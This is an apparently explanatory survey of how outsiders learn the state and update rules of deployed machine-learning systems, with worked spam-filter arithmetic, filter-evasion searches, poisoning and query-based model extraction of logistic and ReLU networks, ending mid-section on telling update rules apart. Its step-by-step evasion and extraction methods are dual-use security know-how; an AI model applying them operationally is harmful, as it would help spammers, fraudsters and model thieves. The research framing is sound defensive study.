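# How outsiders learn the internal state and update rules of deployed machine-learning systems

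## What an attacker needs to know beyond the list of components

Deployed machine-learning systems, such as spam filters, fraud detectors and recommendation services, make decisions for real users with rules derived from data. Many keep changing as new data arrive. Their operators can inspect them directly, but outsiders can only watch what they do, send them inputs and study what their makers have published. Security researchers have asked since the early 2000s how much outsiders can learn this way, because anyone who can predict a filter's decisions can exploit them.

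In *Is predictable spam filtering a vulnerability?*, a post to the security mailing list Bugtraq, Armiento (2004) described a hoax that depends on predicting what a spam filter will drop. Armiento had noticed that one correspondent's mail service silently dropped legitimate messages containing certain combinations of words common in spam. Most people quote the whole message when they reply to it or forward it, so the new message contains those words too. In the hoax, attacker A sends employee B a message that contains such words, asks for "the secret plans", and suggests that B forward the request to the boss, C, if in doubt. B forwards it, but C's filter discards it, and neither B nor C notices. A then forges a reply from C telling B to go ahead.

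Members of the mailing list argued about this for a week. Skoll (2004) replied that a filter that silently drops mail is itself a security risk and must return a failure code. Another member objected that the code would go to A. Skoll answered that it would go to B, who sent the forwarded copy, and that a failure notice in B's inbox would spoil the hoax. Straw (2004) thought the scheme needed too many things to go right: B and C had to use separate mail systems, B had to forward the text verbatim, and B had to be missing from C's whitelist, the list of senders whose mail always gets through. Straw also saw a drawback in rejection codes, which let a spammer probe a mail system and perhaps work out what kind of filtering it uses.

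Straw's objection is fair as a guess at how often the hoax would work. It also lists things A would have to find out. A must know that C has a spam filter and, more importantly, how that filter will handle this particular message in its state on that day.

### Layout, state and update rule

Three kinds of knowledge are involved. The *component layout* is which parts a system has and how they connect: a mail server, for instance, that checks the sending address against a blocklist and passes whatever survives to a learned filter. The *state* is everything the system currently holds that affects its next output, such as learned weights, word counts, thresholds, reputation records or stored memories. The *update rule* is the procedure that turns the present state and new data or feedback into the next state. Two equations tie them together:

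$$y_t = f(s_t, x_t)$$

$$s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t, \text{feedback}_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ (a message), $y_t$ is the output (deliver or drop the message), $s_t$ is the state, $f$ is the procedure that produces outputs, and $U$ is the update rule. The feedback term is whatever the system receives about its own decision, such as a user dragging a message out of the spam folder, though most messages get no feedback.

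In Armiento's hoax, A wants to know $y_t$ for a single $x_t$, B's forwarded copy. A knows from the layout that a word-based filter stands between B and C. Whether the planted words are enough to send the message to spam depends on the state, which consists of the counts C's filter has built up, its threshold, and C's whitelist. A also needs to know the update rule, because the state can change over time. If A tests the wording on Monday and C moves a similar message out of the spam folder on Tuesday, the forwarded copy may land in C's inbox on Wednesday.

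How much of this is secret varies a good deal. SpamBayes, a free spam filter from the early 2000s, is the standard example of a public rule with private state. Anyone can read its source code, but SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its database of words and probabilities comes from the user's training. Most people ran it on their own personal mail, so two users with the same program had different filters.

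Even when a filter's code is public, reading all of it does not reveal which update rule $U$ a given person is running. *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes* (Meyer, 2005) describes four entries to a filter evaluation, all made from the same files, with a small script to choose the configuration. One entry trained on every message straight after classifying it. Another trained only on errors and on messages the filter was unsure about, which is what SpamBayes recommends to its users. After each mistake, the other two went back over the latest 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages until the filter classified them all correctly, up to a limit of ten rounds.

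Gmail's filter has a private rule and private state because Google runs it on its own servers, so outsiders have had to infer its behavior from tests. When a model is shipped to users' devices, an attacker can obtain a copy and try any number of inputs on it without anyone noticing. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes the trade-off in intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. A detector with one global set of rules picks up new intrusions sooner than one that each site trains for itself, but an adversary with access to the shared classifier can check in advance what every installation will accept. Shipping the model does not necessarily reveal the update rule, since the vendor may retrain centrally and send out only the result. If each copy adapts to its owner, the attacker's copy will also diverge from the victim's.

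### A word score, worked through

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) sets out the arithmetic of SpamBayes, which is simple enough to follow by hand. The filter first computes a raw score for each word $w$ from four counts: the numbers of spam and legitimate ("ham") messages in the training data, $N_S$ and $N_H$, and the numbers of each that contain the word, $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$.

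$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

This compares the share of spam that contains the word with the share of ham that does. A word that has turned up once, in a spam message, gets a raw score of exactly 1, which is far too confident. The filter therefore blends the raw score with a neutral starting value $p_0$. With $N(w)$ for the number of training messages that contain the word, and $k$ for the weight of the starting value, the smoothed score is

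$$r(w) = \frac{k}{k+N(w)}\,p_0 + \frac{N(w)}{k+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

In a message to his fellow SpamBayes developers, *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?*, Peters (2003) gives the values then in use as $p_0 = 0.5$ and $k = 0.45$. A word the filter has never seen has $N(w) = 0$ and scores 0.5. After the word appears in one spam message and no ham, it scores $(0.45 \times 0.5 + 1)/1.45 = 0.845$. After a second spam message, it scores $(0.45 \times 0.5 + 2)/2.45 = 0.908$.

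To judge a whole message $E$, SpamBayes takes at most 150 words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any word between 0.4 and 0.6. As Peters noted in *Back to language issue (long)* (2003), gibberish therefore has no effect on the verdict, and without the ignored band there would be a hole for spammers to exploit. The filter combines the $n$ words that remain by a method of Ronald Fisher's for pooling independent tests:

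$$I(E) = \frac{1 + H(E) - S(E)}{2}, \qquad H(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w} \log r(w)\Big)$$

Here $\chi^2_{2n}(z)$ is the probability that a chi-square variable with $2n$ degrees of freedom comes out no larger than $z$, and $S(E)$ is the same expression as $H(E)$ with $1 - r(w)$ in place of $r(w)$. Nelson and colleagues give the default thresholds as 0.15 and 0.9: ham up to the lower one, spam above the upper one, "unsure" in between. (Meyer gives 0.20 for the lower one, and users can change both.)

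For a message with only one word that counts, the formula collapses to $I(E) = r(w)$. Real messages have dozens of such words, but the toy case lets one watch a change of state turn into a change of verdict:

| Spam messages trained on so far that contain the word | Word score | Verdict on a message with no other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 (ignored) | unsure |
| 1 | 0.845 | unsure |
| 2 | 0.908 | spam |

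An outsider can predict this whole sequence without knowing anything about the victim's mail if the word is new to the filter and the filter uses the standard settings and trains on both messages. A word that appears only in spam has a raw score of 1 in any mailbox that holds some ham, because the share of ham containing it is zero.

When a filter has already seen a word, the effect of one more message containing it depends on how many ham and spam messages the filter has been trained on. Peters imagined a user who has trained the filter on 30,000 ham messages and 100 spam, with the word "fudge" in 100 of the ham and none of the spam. The word's score is 0.0022, very strong evidence of ham, but it rises to about 0.75 after "fudge" appears in one spam message. In a balanced mailbox with 5,000 messages of each kind and "fudge" again in 100 of the ham and none of the spam, the score also starts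 at 0.0022, but by the same formula one spam message raises it only to 0.012.

Peters was writing about an optional setting that reduces such swings when the training data are lopsided. At the time, it was on in the Outlook version and, as far as Peters knew, off everywhere else. Turning it on raises the score for "fudge" in the lopsided mailbox from 0.0022 to 0.287, with the same counts. An attacker who had stolen the entire word database but guessed this setting wrong would badly misjudge the word.

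### What an outsider gets to see

A *query* is an input that someone sends to a system to learn from its response. An outsider with *label access* sees only the system's decision (ham, unsure or spam), while one with *score access* also sees a number such as a probability. In the toy case above, an outsider with label access sees no change after the first spam message and a change from unsure to spam after the second. With score access, the outsider can see how much the score changed after each message.

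The difference between score access and label access matters even more for learning the update rule. One user might train the filter on every message, while another follows the recommended practice and trains only on errors and messages the filter is unsure about. The filter is unsure about the first two copies of the toy spam, so both users train on them and both scores reach 0.908. It then recognises the third copy as spam. The first user trains on it anyway, which raises the score to 0.935, while the second user doesn't, so the score stays at 0.908. An outsider who sees scores could then tell the two users apart, but one who sees only labels could not, however many more copies of the message arrived, because both filters would label every copy "spam".

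This is a question of *identifiability*, meaning whether unlimited observations of the available kind could single out one state or rule from its rivals. In Peters's "fudge" example, an attacker can't identify the state from queries about that word alone, because no number of them would distinguish the lopsided mailbox from the balanced one. Queries about other words might, and so might watching a single update. An attacker who is only short of queries can wait and make more, but if the state or rule isn't identifiable, the attacker needs a different kind of observation.

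Mail senders are not normally told even the label the system gave their message. They depend on a *feedback channel*, which is any route by which an outsider finds out what the system did. A bounce message is one. A remote image is another, because the recipient's mail program fetches it from the sender's server when the message is opened, and the sender learns that somebody has read it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) report in *The security of machine learning* that mail operators commonly shut off both, but that nobody can remove every such channel and limiting them only makes the attacker work harder. Straw's preferred design puts suspect mail in an archive and sends the report to the recipient, so the sender learns nothing.

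A system can also leak information through how it runs, which is called a *side channel*. The usual example is response time. Barreno and colleagues mention that filters that analyse pictures take significantly longer than those that read only text, so an outsider who could measure the delay might learn that the system includes an image analyser, whatever the verdict on the message.

*Passive observation* means drawing inferences from behaviour that occurs anyway, as Armiento did after finding that ordinary mail had vanished. *Active probing* means sending inputs chosen to be informative. Probing reveals more per response, but it can expose the attacker, and it may change a system that learns from its inputs. For example, a spammer who tests a new word on a filter that trains on every message changes that word's score.

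The outsider can pool the responses to train a *surrogate model*, which imitates the target and can be studied in its place. Experiments on the surrogate require no queries to the target and attract no attention. The results stay useful until the next *retraining*, when the operator updates the deployed model on newer data and the surrogate may no longer match it. Nelson and colleagues considered an organisation that retrains its filter periodically, for instance every week.

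What an attacker needs to know depends on the aim. *Evasion* is changing an input so that a fixed model misjudges it, which requires knowing something about $f$ and the present state. *Poisoning* is feeding a model data that changes what it learns, which requires knowing something about $U$, starting with whether the hostile data will be used in training at all. Nelson and colleagues considered several ways a mail filter might be retrained. If the victim retrains on all mail, anything the attacker sends is included. If the victim labels a training set by hand, the attack messages are included and correctly labeled as spam. If the victim retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attack messages must also fool the current filter, so the attacker needs to know something about its state. A poisoner may otherwise need to know little about the state. Nelson and colleagues' broadest attack on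 SpamBayes required knowing only the language of the victim's mail.

### What the early taxonomies assume

Between 2006 and 2011, a group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, published three papers that classify attacks of this kind along three axes. The first is *influence*: a causative attack alters the training process, and an exploratory attack does not. The second is *security violation*: an integrity attack gets harmful input accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors, typically by blocking legitimate input, that the system is no longer useful. The third is *specificity*, which ranges from attacks that target one particular input to attacks that aim for any error at all. Poisoning is causative, and ordinary spam evasion is an exploratory attack on integrity. Armiento's hoax is harder to classify. It does not alter training and exploits the blocking of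 a single legitimate message, so it is a targeted exploratory attack on availability, a kind that the 2010 paper calls uncommon against the learning part of a system.

The definition of an "exploratory" attack changed between 2006 and 2011. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues wrote that such attacks "attempt to discover information about the state of the learner", so discovery was itself the attack. By 2010 the term meant exploiting misclassifications without affecting training. Probing was one way to do this, but an attacker with enough prior knowledge could skip it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) brought discovery back into the definition, now of information about the detector or its training data. It also added privacy as a third type of violation, in which attackers use a system's responses to infer confidential facts about the people in that data.

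All three papers assume that the attacker starts with considerable knowledge. The 2006 paper treats the learning algorithm as common knowledge. An adversary who doesn't know what type of boundary separates accepted from rejected inputs might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the algorithm might learn enough of the state from "a few well-chosen probes". The 2010 paper adds that the attacker often has partial or complete information about the training set. It presents this assumption as accurate in most cases and, if wrong, preferable to underestimating the attacker. Huang and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into the learning algorithm, the feature space (the properties of an input that the algorithm looks at, such as which words occur) and the data. An adversary with all three can build the learned classifier exactly without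 querying the original, though they consider such an adversary unrealistically strong.

The generous assumptions about what attackers know are justified by Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic hopes of secrecy. This is sound advice for designers, but it isn't evidence of what attackers actually know. The assumptions happen to be true for SpamBayes, since its code is public. For Gmail they are a precaution, and how close real outsiders come to having that knowledge has to be found out case by case.

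Knowing the learning algorithm also reveals only part of the update rule. The algorithm determines how a message changes the counts once it enters training, but not which messages enter, who labels them or how often the system retrains. Meyer's entries differed in which messages they trained on, when they trained and how they split messages into words. Huang and colleagues call repeated retraining perhaps the least well understood aspect of learning among adversaries. Retraining can make an attacker's knowledge out of date, but it can also let the attacker build up a weak attack over many rounds.

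They also point out that an attacker can evade a classifier without recovering its full internal state. For some broad classes of classifier, partial knowledge of the general structure is enough to search for an input that gets through. A spammer may need only one message that works. Armiento's attacker likewise has to be right about only one message, and needs to know almost none of the counts in C's database.

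Practitioners use a looser vocabulary. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines reconnaissance as actively or passively gathering information about an AI system to plan future operations. The 2026 version gives an organisation's AI capabilities and research efforts as examples of such information, and the associated techniques include searching its papers, preprints and technical blogs. These would mostly reveal the layout, and possibly the general form of the update rule. *ATLAS* places work closer to learning the state and update rule under other headings, including "AI Model Access" for gaining some way to use the model, "Discovery" for exploring the surroundings, often after a break-in, and "AI Attack Staging" for preparations such as training a proxy (another name for a surrogate model). The effort to learn a system's state and update rule from outside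 could fairly be called "deep reconnaissance", though this is not an established term.

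## Theory: how many queries reveal a model that stays fixed

An outsider's task is easiest to analyse when the model does not change. The state is then a fixed list of unknown numbers, and the theory concerns how many queries the outsider needs to determine all of them, or enough of them to be useful.

### Score access: each response is an equation

A logistic model, one of the simplest kinds of spam filter, multiplies each of $n$ features of a message by a weight, adds an offset $b$, and converts the total into a probability of spam:

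$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b)}}$$

With score access, an outsider can undo the conversion. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that each score then gives a linear equation in the unknown weights:

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b$$

There are $n+1$ unknowns, so $n+1$ queries are enough, provided that none of the equations follows from the others. Fewer will not do.

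Take a filter that looks at only two words, "prize" and "meeting", and measures how often each occurs per hundred words. It calls a message spam when the probability exceeds 0.5. An outsider sends three messages:

| "prize" per 100 words | "meeting" per 100 words | Score | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.231 | −1.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.690 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 | −2.20 |

The first message gives the offset, −1.20. Subtracting it from the other two totals gives a weight of 2.00 for "prize" and −1.00 for "meeting". The outsider can now calculate any other score without another query. A message with "prize" at 2 and "meeting" at 1 has a total of $4 - 1 - 1.2 = 1.8$, so it will score 0.858.

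Rounding the scores to three decimals did no harm here, but it would have with a more extreme message. With "prize" at 10, the score would round to 1.000, and the equation would have no finite solution.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic models that they had trained on public data sets, and copied every one with $n+1$ queries, 41 on average and 113 at most. No query depends on an earlier response, so an attacker can send them all in one batch. The number does not grow with the amount of training data either. On Amazon's prediction service, which returned scores to its users, they copied a model that recognises handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. (The "victims" on such services were models in their own accounts.)

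For a small neural network the equations are no longer linear, and Tramèr and colleagues had to solve them by numerical search, which can return a wrong answer. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries produced a copy that matched it on 97.2% of random inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.99%. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey, reports that equation solving usually takes one to four queries per parameter.

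### Label access: searching for the boundary

Suppose the same filter returns only "spam" or "ham". The message without either word is ham and the message with "prize" at 1 is spam, so the verdict must flip somewhere in between. The outsider tries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the flip, and repeats. The verdict is ham at 0.5, spam at 0.75, spam at 0.625 and ham at 0.5625. After seven queries, the outsider knows that the flip, whose true value is 0.6, lies between 0.594 and 0.602.

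Locating the line takes two flips, so the outsider keeps "prize" at 1 and varies "meeting" between 0 (spam) and 1 (ham). Another seven queries place this second flip between 0.797 and 0.805; the true value is 0.8. The line through the two points gives "prize" about twice the weight of "meeting", with the opposite sign and an error of at most 2% in the ratio. Including the three endpoint messages, this took 17 queries, compared with three when the model returns scores. Each further query in a search halves the interval containing the flip. With $n$ features, the outsider needs $n$ such points in general position.

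Labels alone do not identify the scale of the weights, however long the search goes on. A filter with weights 20 and −10 and offset −12 gives every message the same label as the original, although its score for the message with "prize" at 1 is 0.9997 instead of 0.690. A spammer who only wants to get through does not need to know the scale.

For models with more classes or a hidden layer, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries to reach more than 99% agreement with the target model when it returned only labels as when it returned scores.

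### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, started from what a spammer wants, which is a message that passes the filter and still sells the product. Their problem, *adversarial classifier reverse engineering* (ACRE), gives the attacker one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and label access for any others. A cost function measures how far a message $x$ departs from $x^a$, the one the spammer would ideally send:

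$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x^a_i|$$

The number $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. Removing the product's name, for instance, costs more than removing most other words. The *minimal adversarial cost* is the cost of the cheapest message that the filter $c$ lets through (with $c(x)=0$ for ham):

$$\mathrm{MAC} = \min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

A family of filters is "ACRE $k$-learnable" if an attacker can always find a passing message that costs at most $k$ times this minimum. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the filter and the two starting messages.

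Lowd and Meek proved that linear filters with continuous features are $(1+\varepsilon)$-learnable for these cost functions, so the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired. The proof uses the fact that the lowest-cost way past the filter changes a single feature, the one with the most weight per unit of cost. In the two-word filter, a spammer who wants to send the message with "prize" at 1 can cut "prize" by 0.4 or add 0.8 of "meeting". If both words cost 1 per unit, cutting "prize" costs less. If cutting "prize" costs 3 per unit because the prize is the whole point of the message, the cut costs 1.2 and adding "meeting" is better at 0.8. To find the weights, the algorithm changes the blocked message into the passing one, one feature at a time, until the label flips, which identifies one feature that affects the label. It then runs a binary search on each of the other features.

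Many spam filters record only whether a word is present, which rules out this kind of search. An outsider can then detect a word's weight only by finding a message whose verdict changes when that word is added or removed. If the word has little weight, the other words in the message must already bring the total very close to the threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether such a message exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their proof shows that the task includes the problem of picking numbers from a list to reach an exact sum.

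Even so, they found an attack that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes when every change costs the same. It starts with the passing message and lists the words in which it differs from the ideal spam. It then undoes any unnecessary change and replaces two changes with one whenever the result still passes. If the attack stopped while some other message could get through with fewer than half as many changes, the most helpful change in that message would do more than the two least helpful changes on the current list combined, so the attack could have made another replacement.

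Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. The simulated spammer knew only a list of words, either 23,000 from a dictionary or a selection of 1,000. In the median run, the spammer changed 11 to 17% more words than the minimum needed, depending on the filter and the list, and no run exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 with a short list to 261,000 with the dictionary, and the worst run took about 6.5 million. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which no change to the body of the message changed the filter's classification.

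The short lists worked almost as well as the dictionary and took about a tenth of the queries, so an attacker doesn't need most of the filter's vocabulary. An attacker can feasibly send 9,000 test messages to their own account, though this is conspicuous, and the filter has to stay the same throughout.

### Evasion without reconstruction

In the two-word example, the spammer could have stopped after the two binary searches, without working out the line between spam and ham. Both searches started from the spam message, so the points where the label flipped to ham, 0.4 and 0.8 away, were already ways to get past the filter.

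*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended this idea from linear filters to any classifier for which either the blocked inputs or the passing ones form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. An example is an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal traffic.

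When the blocked set is convex, the attacker picks a cost $C$ and tests the $2D$ inputs that spend all of it on one of the $D$ features, up or down. If the classifier blocks all of them, convexity guarantees that it also blocks every input that costs $C$ or less. If one passes, the attacker has a way out at cost $C$. Either answer narrows the range for the minimal cost, and a binary search on $C$ comes within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of it in

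$$L_\varepsilon = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

steps, where $C^-$ is the cost of an input known to pass and $C^+$ a positive cost known to be too low. With 1,000 features, bounds that differ by a factor of 1,000, and a target of 10% above the minimum, this comes to 7 steps and at most 14,000 queries. A refined version of the search needs on the order of $L_\varepsilon + \sqrt{L_\varepsilon}\,D$ queries. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than the larger of $D$ and $L_\varepsilon$, here 1,000.

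Reconstructing a general convex boundary, however, can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with $D$, because the boundary may have a different shape in every direction. An evader needs only one point just outside it. For linear classifiers, Nelson and colleagues report in *Classifier Evasion*, a position paper from the same group, that reconstruction takes as many queries as evasion.

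The good bounds also depend on which set is convex and how changes are measured. If the passing set is convex instead of the blocked set, the passing input that needs the smallest change may lie between the $2D$ test inputs. The best method that *Classifier Evasion* cites for this case needs on the order of $D^5$ queries, which is polynomial but comes to $10^{15}$ for 1,000 features. If the size of a change is measured as straight-line distance, instead of by adding up the changes to each feature, the number of queries can be exponential even when the blocked set is convex.

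### Neural networks: weights from kinks

Most research on recovering neural network weights concerns networks of *ReLU* neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,z)$, so it is off when the sum is negative and on when it is positive. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its input. When a neuron switches, the slope changes abruptly.

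In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these kinks to recover the weights. Suppose a hidden neuron computes $z = 2x_1 - x_2 - 1.2$ and the network multiplies its output by 3. When the neuron switches on, the slope of the output with respect to $x_1$ changes by $3 \times 2 = 6$, and the slope with respect to $x_2$ by $3 \times (-1) = -3$. The other neurons do not switch at that point, so their contributions cancel when the attacker subtracts one side's slope from the other's. The ratio of 6 to −3 is the ratio of the neuron's weights, and the position of the kink gives its offset on the same scale. The attacker finds kinks by searching along random lines through the input space. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker can calculate its output and go on to the next.

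A kink does not show on which side of it the neuron is active. Since $\max(0,z) = z + \max(0,-z)$, a neuron and its mirror image differ only by a linear term, which other parts of the network could supply. Carlini and colleagues could determine the correct side efficiently when the layers narrow from input to output. For other networks, they had to try all $2^m$ combinations of sides in a layer of $m$ neurons, which takes few extra queries but exponential computation. With about 3 million queries and in under an hour, they copied a network with 100,480 parameters so closely that its output never differed from the original's by more than $2^{-25}$.

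In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues removed the exponential step. They demonstrated their technique on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

Both methods need the network's raw output. An attacker who sees only labels can still find the boundary between two classes by binary search and then follow it. The boundary is flat except where a neuron switches on or off, which makes it bend. With enough bends from the same neuron, the attacker can work out that neuron's weights up to scale and sign. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to recover functionally equivalent ReLU networks this way, with up to 100,000 parameters, but its method takes exponential time to find the signs. Carlini and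 other co-authors published a polynomial-time method in 2025.

The 2025 method runs in polynomial time but is slow in practice. It has to sort the bends by neuron, a step its inventors left out of their timings because it would have taken weeks. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) cut the time to sort 2,000 bends from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. They then recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic image classifier, in under 13 hours with about 2.1 billion label queries.

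In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo published the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels with no inside information at any stage, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. Their method works out the signs from bends that the attacker has already collected. The target networks classified small pictures of digits or clothes, and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and about 14,000 parameters in all. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5 to 100% of test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, so the figures do not directly measure agreement on real pictures.

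The attack took 5.3 billion queries for the networks with four hidden layers and 106 billion for those with six. At 1,000 queries a second, those attacks would take two months and more than three years, respectively. Even with four hidden layers, the attack needed about 13,000 times as many queries per parameter as Carlini and colleagues did with full outputs, though their network had only one hidden layer.

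### Which assumptions fail in deployed systems

| Problem | Response | What the attacker must know | Precision | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a logistic model | score | features, type of model | scores not rounded to 0 or 1 | $n+1$ |
| Evade a linear filter cheaply | label | features, own costs, type of model | exact, consistent labels | polynomial |
| Evade when the blocked set is convex | label | features, own costs, which set is convex | exact, consistent labels | order of $L_\varepsilon + \sqrt{L_\varepsilon}\,D$ |
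| Copy a ReLU network (2020) | full output | features, layer sizes | 64-bit arithmetic | about 3 million for 100,480 parameters |
| Copy a ReLU network (2026) | label | features, layer sizes | high-precision arithmetic | 5.3 to 106 billion for about 14,000 parameters |

Every result in the table assumes that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values. For spam filters, this is the weakest assumption, because a spammer can only write a message, which the filter converts into features by a procedure that may be secret. *Classifier Evasion* adds that several messages can produce the same features, and that some combinations correspond to no message. Lowd and Meek's experiment suggests that a partial list of words is often enough for evasion, but copying a filter exactly requires the whole mapping from messages to features. That mapping is public for SpamBayes, and Tramèr and colleagues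 showed that outsiders can sometimes infer parts of such a mapping from a prediction service's responses.

The type of response matters almost as much. In 2016, prediction services commonly returned scores, but a spammer usually needs a test account even to see a label.

An attacker no longer needs to know the layout of an image classifier in advance. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered the layout exactly for every convolutional network they tested, whether they used full outputs or only labels. Each neuron in such a network takes input from a small patch of the image and has zero weight elsewhere, so the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights reveals the size and spacing of the patches. Other researchers had already worked out how to find the layer sizes of fully connected networks.

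Numerical precision is still an obstacle. The attacks on neural networks compare outputs or boundaries at points extremely close together, and small errors in one layer grow in the next. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and fairly small or simple networks, and rules them out for its own larger convolutional models, which run in 16 bits. Nobody has recovered all the weights of a large commercial language model this way, although researchers have extracted a single layer from some.

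All of these results also hold only if the model stays fixed. Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether an attack that defeats a filter today will be of any use after the operator retrains it.

### Weights that no query can tell apart

An outsider cannot recover a network's weights exactly, even with perfect precision and unlimited queries, because different weights can compute the same function. For any positive $c$, $\max(0,cz) = c\max(0,z)$, so the neuron in the earlier example, with weights 2 and −1, offset −1.2 and an output multiplied by 3, is interchangeable with one that has weights 20 and −10, offset −12 and an output multiplied by 0.3. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes the ReLU attacks as recovering weights only up to an isomorphism,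 that is, up to changes that leave the function intact.

Queries also cannot reveal the weights of a neuron that never switches on. Ito and colleagues could not recover such "dead" neurons in their trained networks, or neurons that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. Because the rarely active neurons do affect the network's output, missing them may explain some of the remaining disagreements. If queries return only labels, an outsider also cannot determine the scale or offset of the class scores, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which one is highest.

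Other weights seem hidden but can be recovered. A neuron's kink gives no information about its weight on an input that is always zero along the kink, even if that input matters elsewhere. Ito and colleagues recovered such weights from the kinks of the next layer.

This ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting a fixed model, because every equivalent set of weights gives the same outputs, but it can matter once the model learns. Take a network with one input and one neuron, $a\max(0,wx)$. The settings $w=1$, $a=1$ and $w=10$, $a=0.1$ compute the same function. A small step of gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the output in proportion to $a^2+w^2$, which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. The same training example therefore moves the second network's output about fifty times as far as the first's. Similarly, one spam message containing "fudge" had a large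 effect in Peters's lopsided mailbox and hardly any in the balanced one.

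## Theory: inferring a changing state and the rule that changes it

The methods in the previous section combine the responses to many queries, which is valid only if every response came from the same state. If the state changes partway through, a binary search can settle on a wrong answer. In the two-word example, the verdict flipped from ham to spam with "prize" at 0.6, and the first two tests placed the flip between 0.5 and 0.75. Suppose the filter then retrains and the flip moves to 0.8. The outsider keeps halving the interval, sees "ham" every time and closes in on 0.75, which is wrong for both the old state and the new one. No response contradicts this estimate. The outsider would notice the error only by testing 0.75 again, which now comes back as ham.

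Repeating a query can change the target, because the target may learn from it. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which two players alternately take one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent, a program that learns as it plays, goes first and takes two. The player can then take two, leaving four, or take one, leaving five. Either way, the opponent can win by leaving three, so the player wins only if the opponent makes a mistake. The player can find out whether the opponent makes mistakes with four stones left only by leaving four, and every win gives the opponent another example of a losing reply. Ten wins in a row may therefore overstate the chance of an eleventh, because each was against an earlier version of the opponent. The same concern arises in fraud detection, where the operator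 can use each fraud it discovers to update the detector.

### Telling two update rules apart

An outsider who allows for a changing state may still be unable to tell which rule changes it. For example, suppose two copies of a spam filter score words as SpamBayes does, and both start from 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages, with "prize" in 100 of the spam and none of the ham. The "train-on-everything" filter trains on every message it labels spam or ham, using its own label unless the user corrects it. The "corrections-only" filter trains only when the user corrects it.

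Now 50 ordinary spam and 50 ordinary ham messages arrive, five of the spam messages contain "prize", and both filters label everything correctly. The corrections-only filter doesn't change, while in the other filter the score for "prize" rises from 0.99776 to 0.99787. Both scores round to 0.998, so even an outsider who sees scores to three decimals can't tell the filters apart using a message whose only evidence is "prize". More mail of the same kind would not help much, because it matches what both filters have already learned.

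A better experiment uses a word that neither filter has seen, such as "zorvex". The outsider puts it in a message that is obviously spam. Both filters label the message correctly, so the user has nothing to correct. The train-on-everything filter has now counted "zorvex" once in spam and scores it 0.845, while the corrections-only filter still scores it 0.5. The outsider then sends a message in which "zorvex" is the only evidence:

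| Obvious spam messages sent with "zorvex" | Train-on-everything filter | Corrections-only filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.845, unsure | 0.5, unsure |
| 2 | 0.908, spam | 0.5, unsure |

One planted message is enough for an outsider with score access, but an outsider with label access needs two. The train-on-everything filter also trains on the test message that follows the two planted ones, so a second test would measure a different state.

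The general recipe is to find a message $x$ after which the two candidate rules, $U_1$ and $U_2$, would leave the filter in different states, and a test message $x'$ that makes the difference visible:

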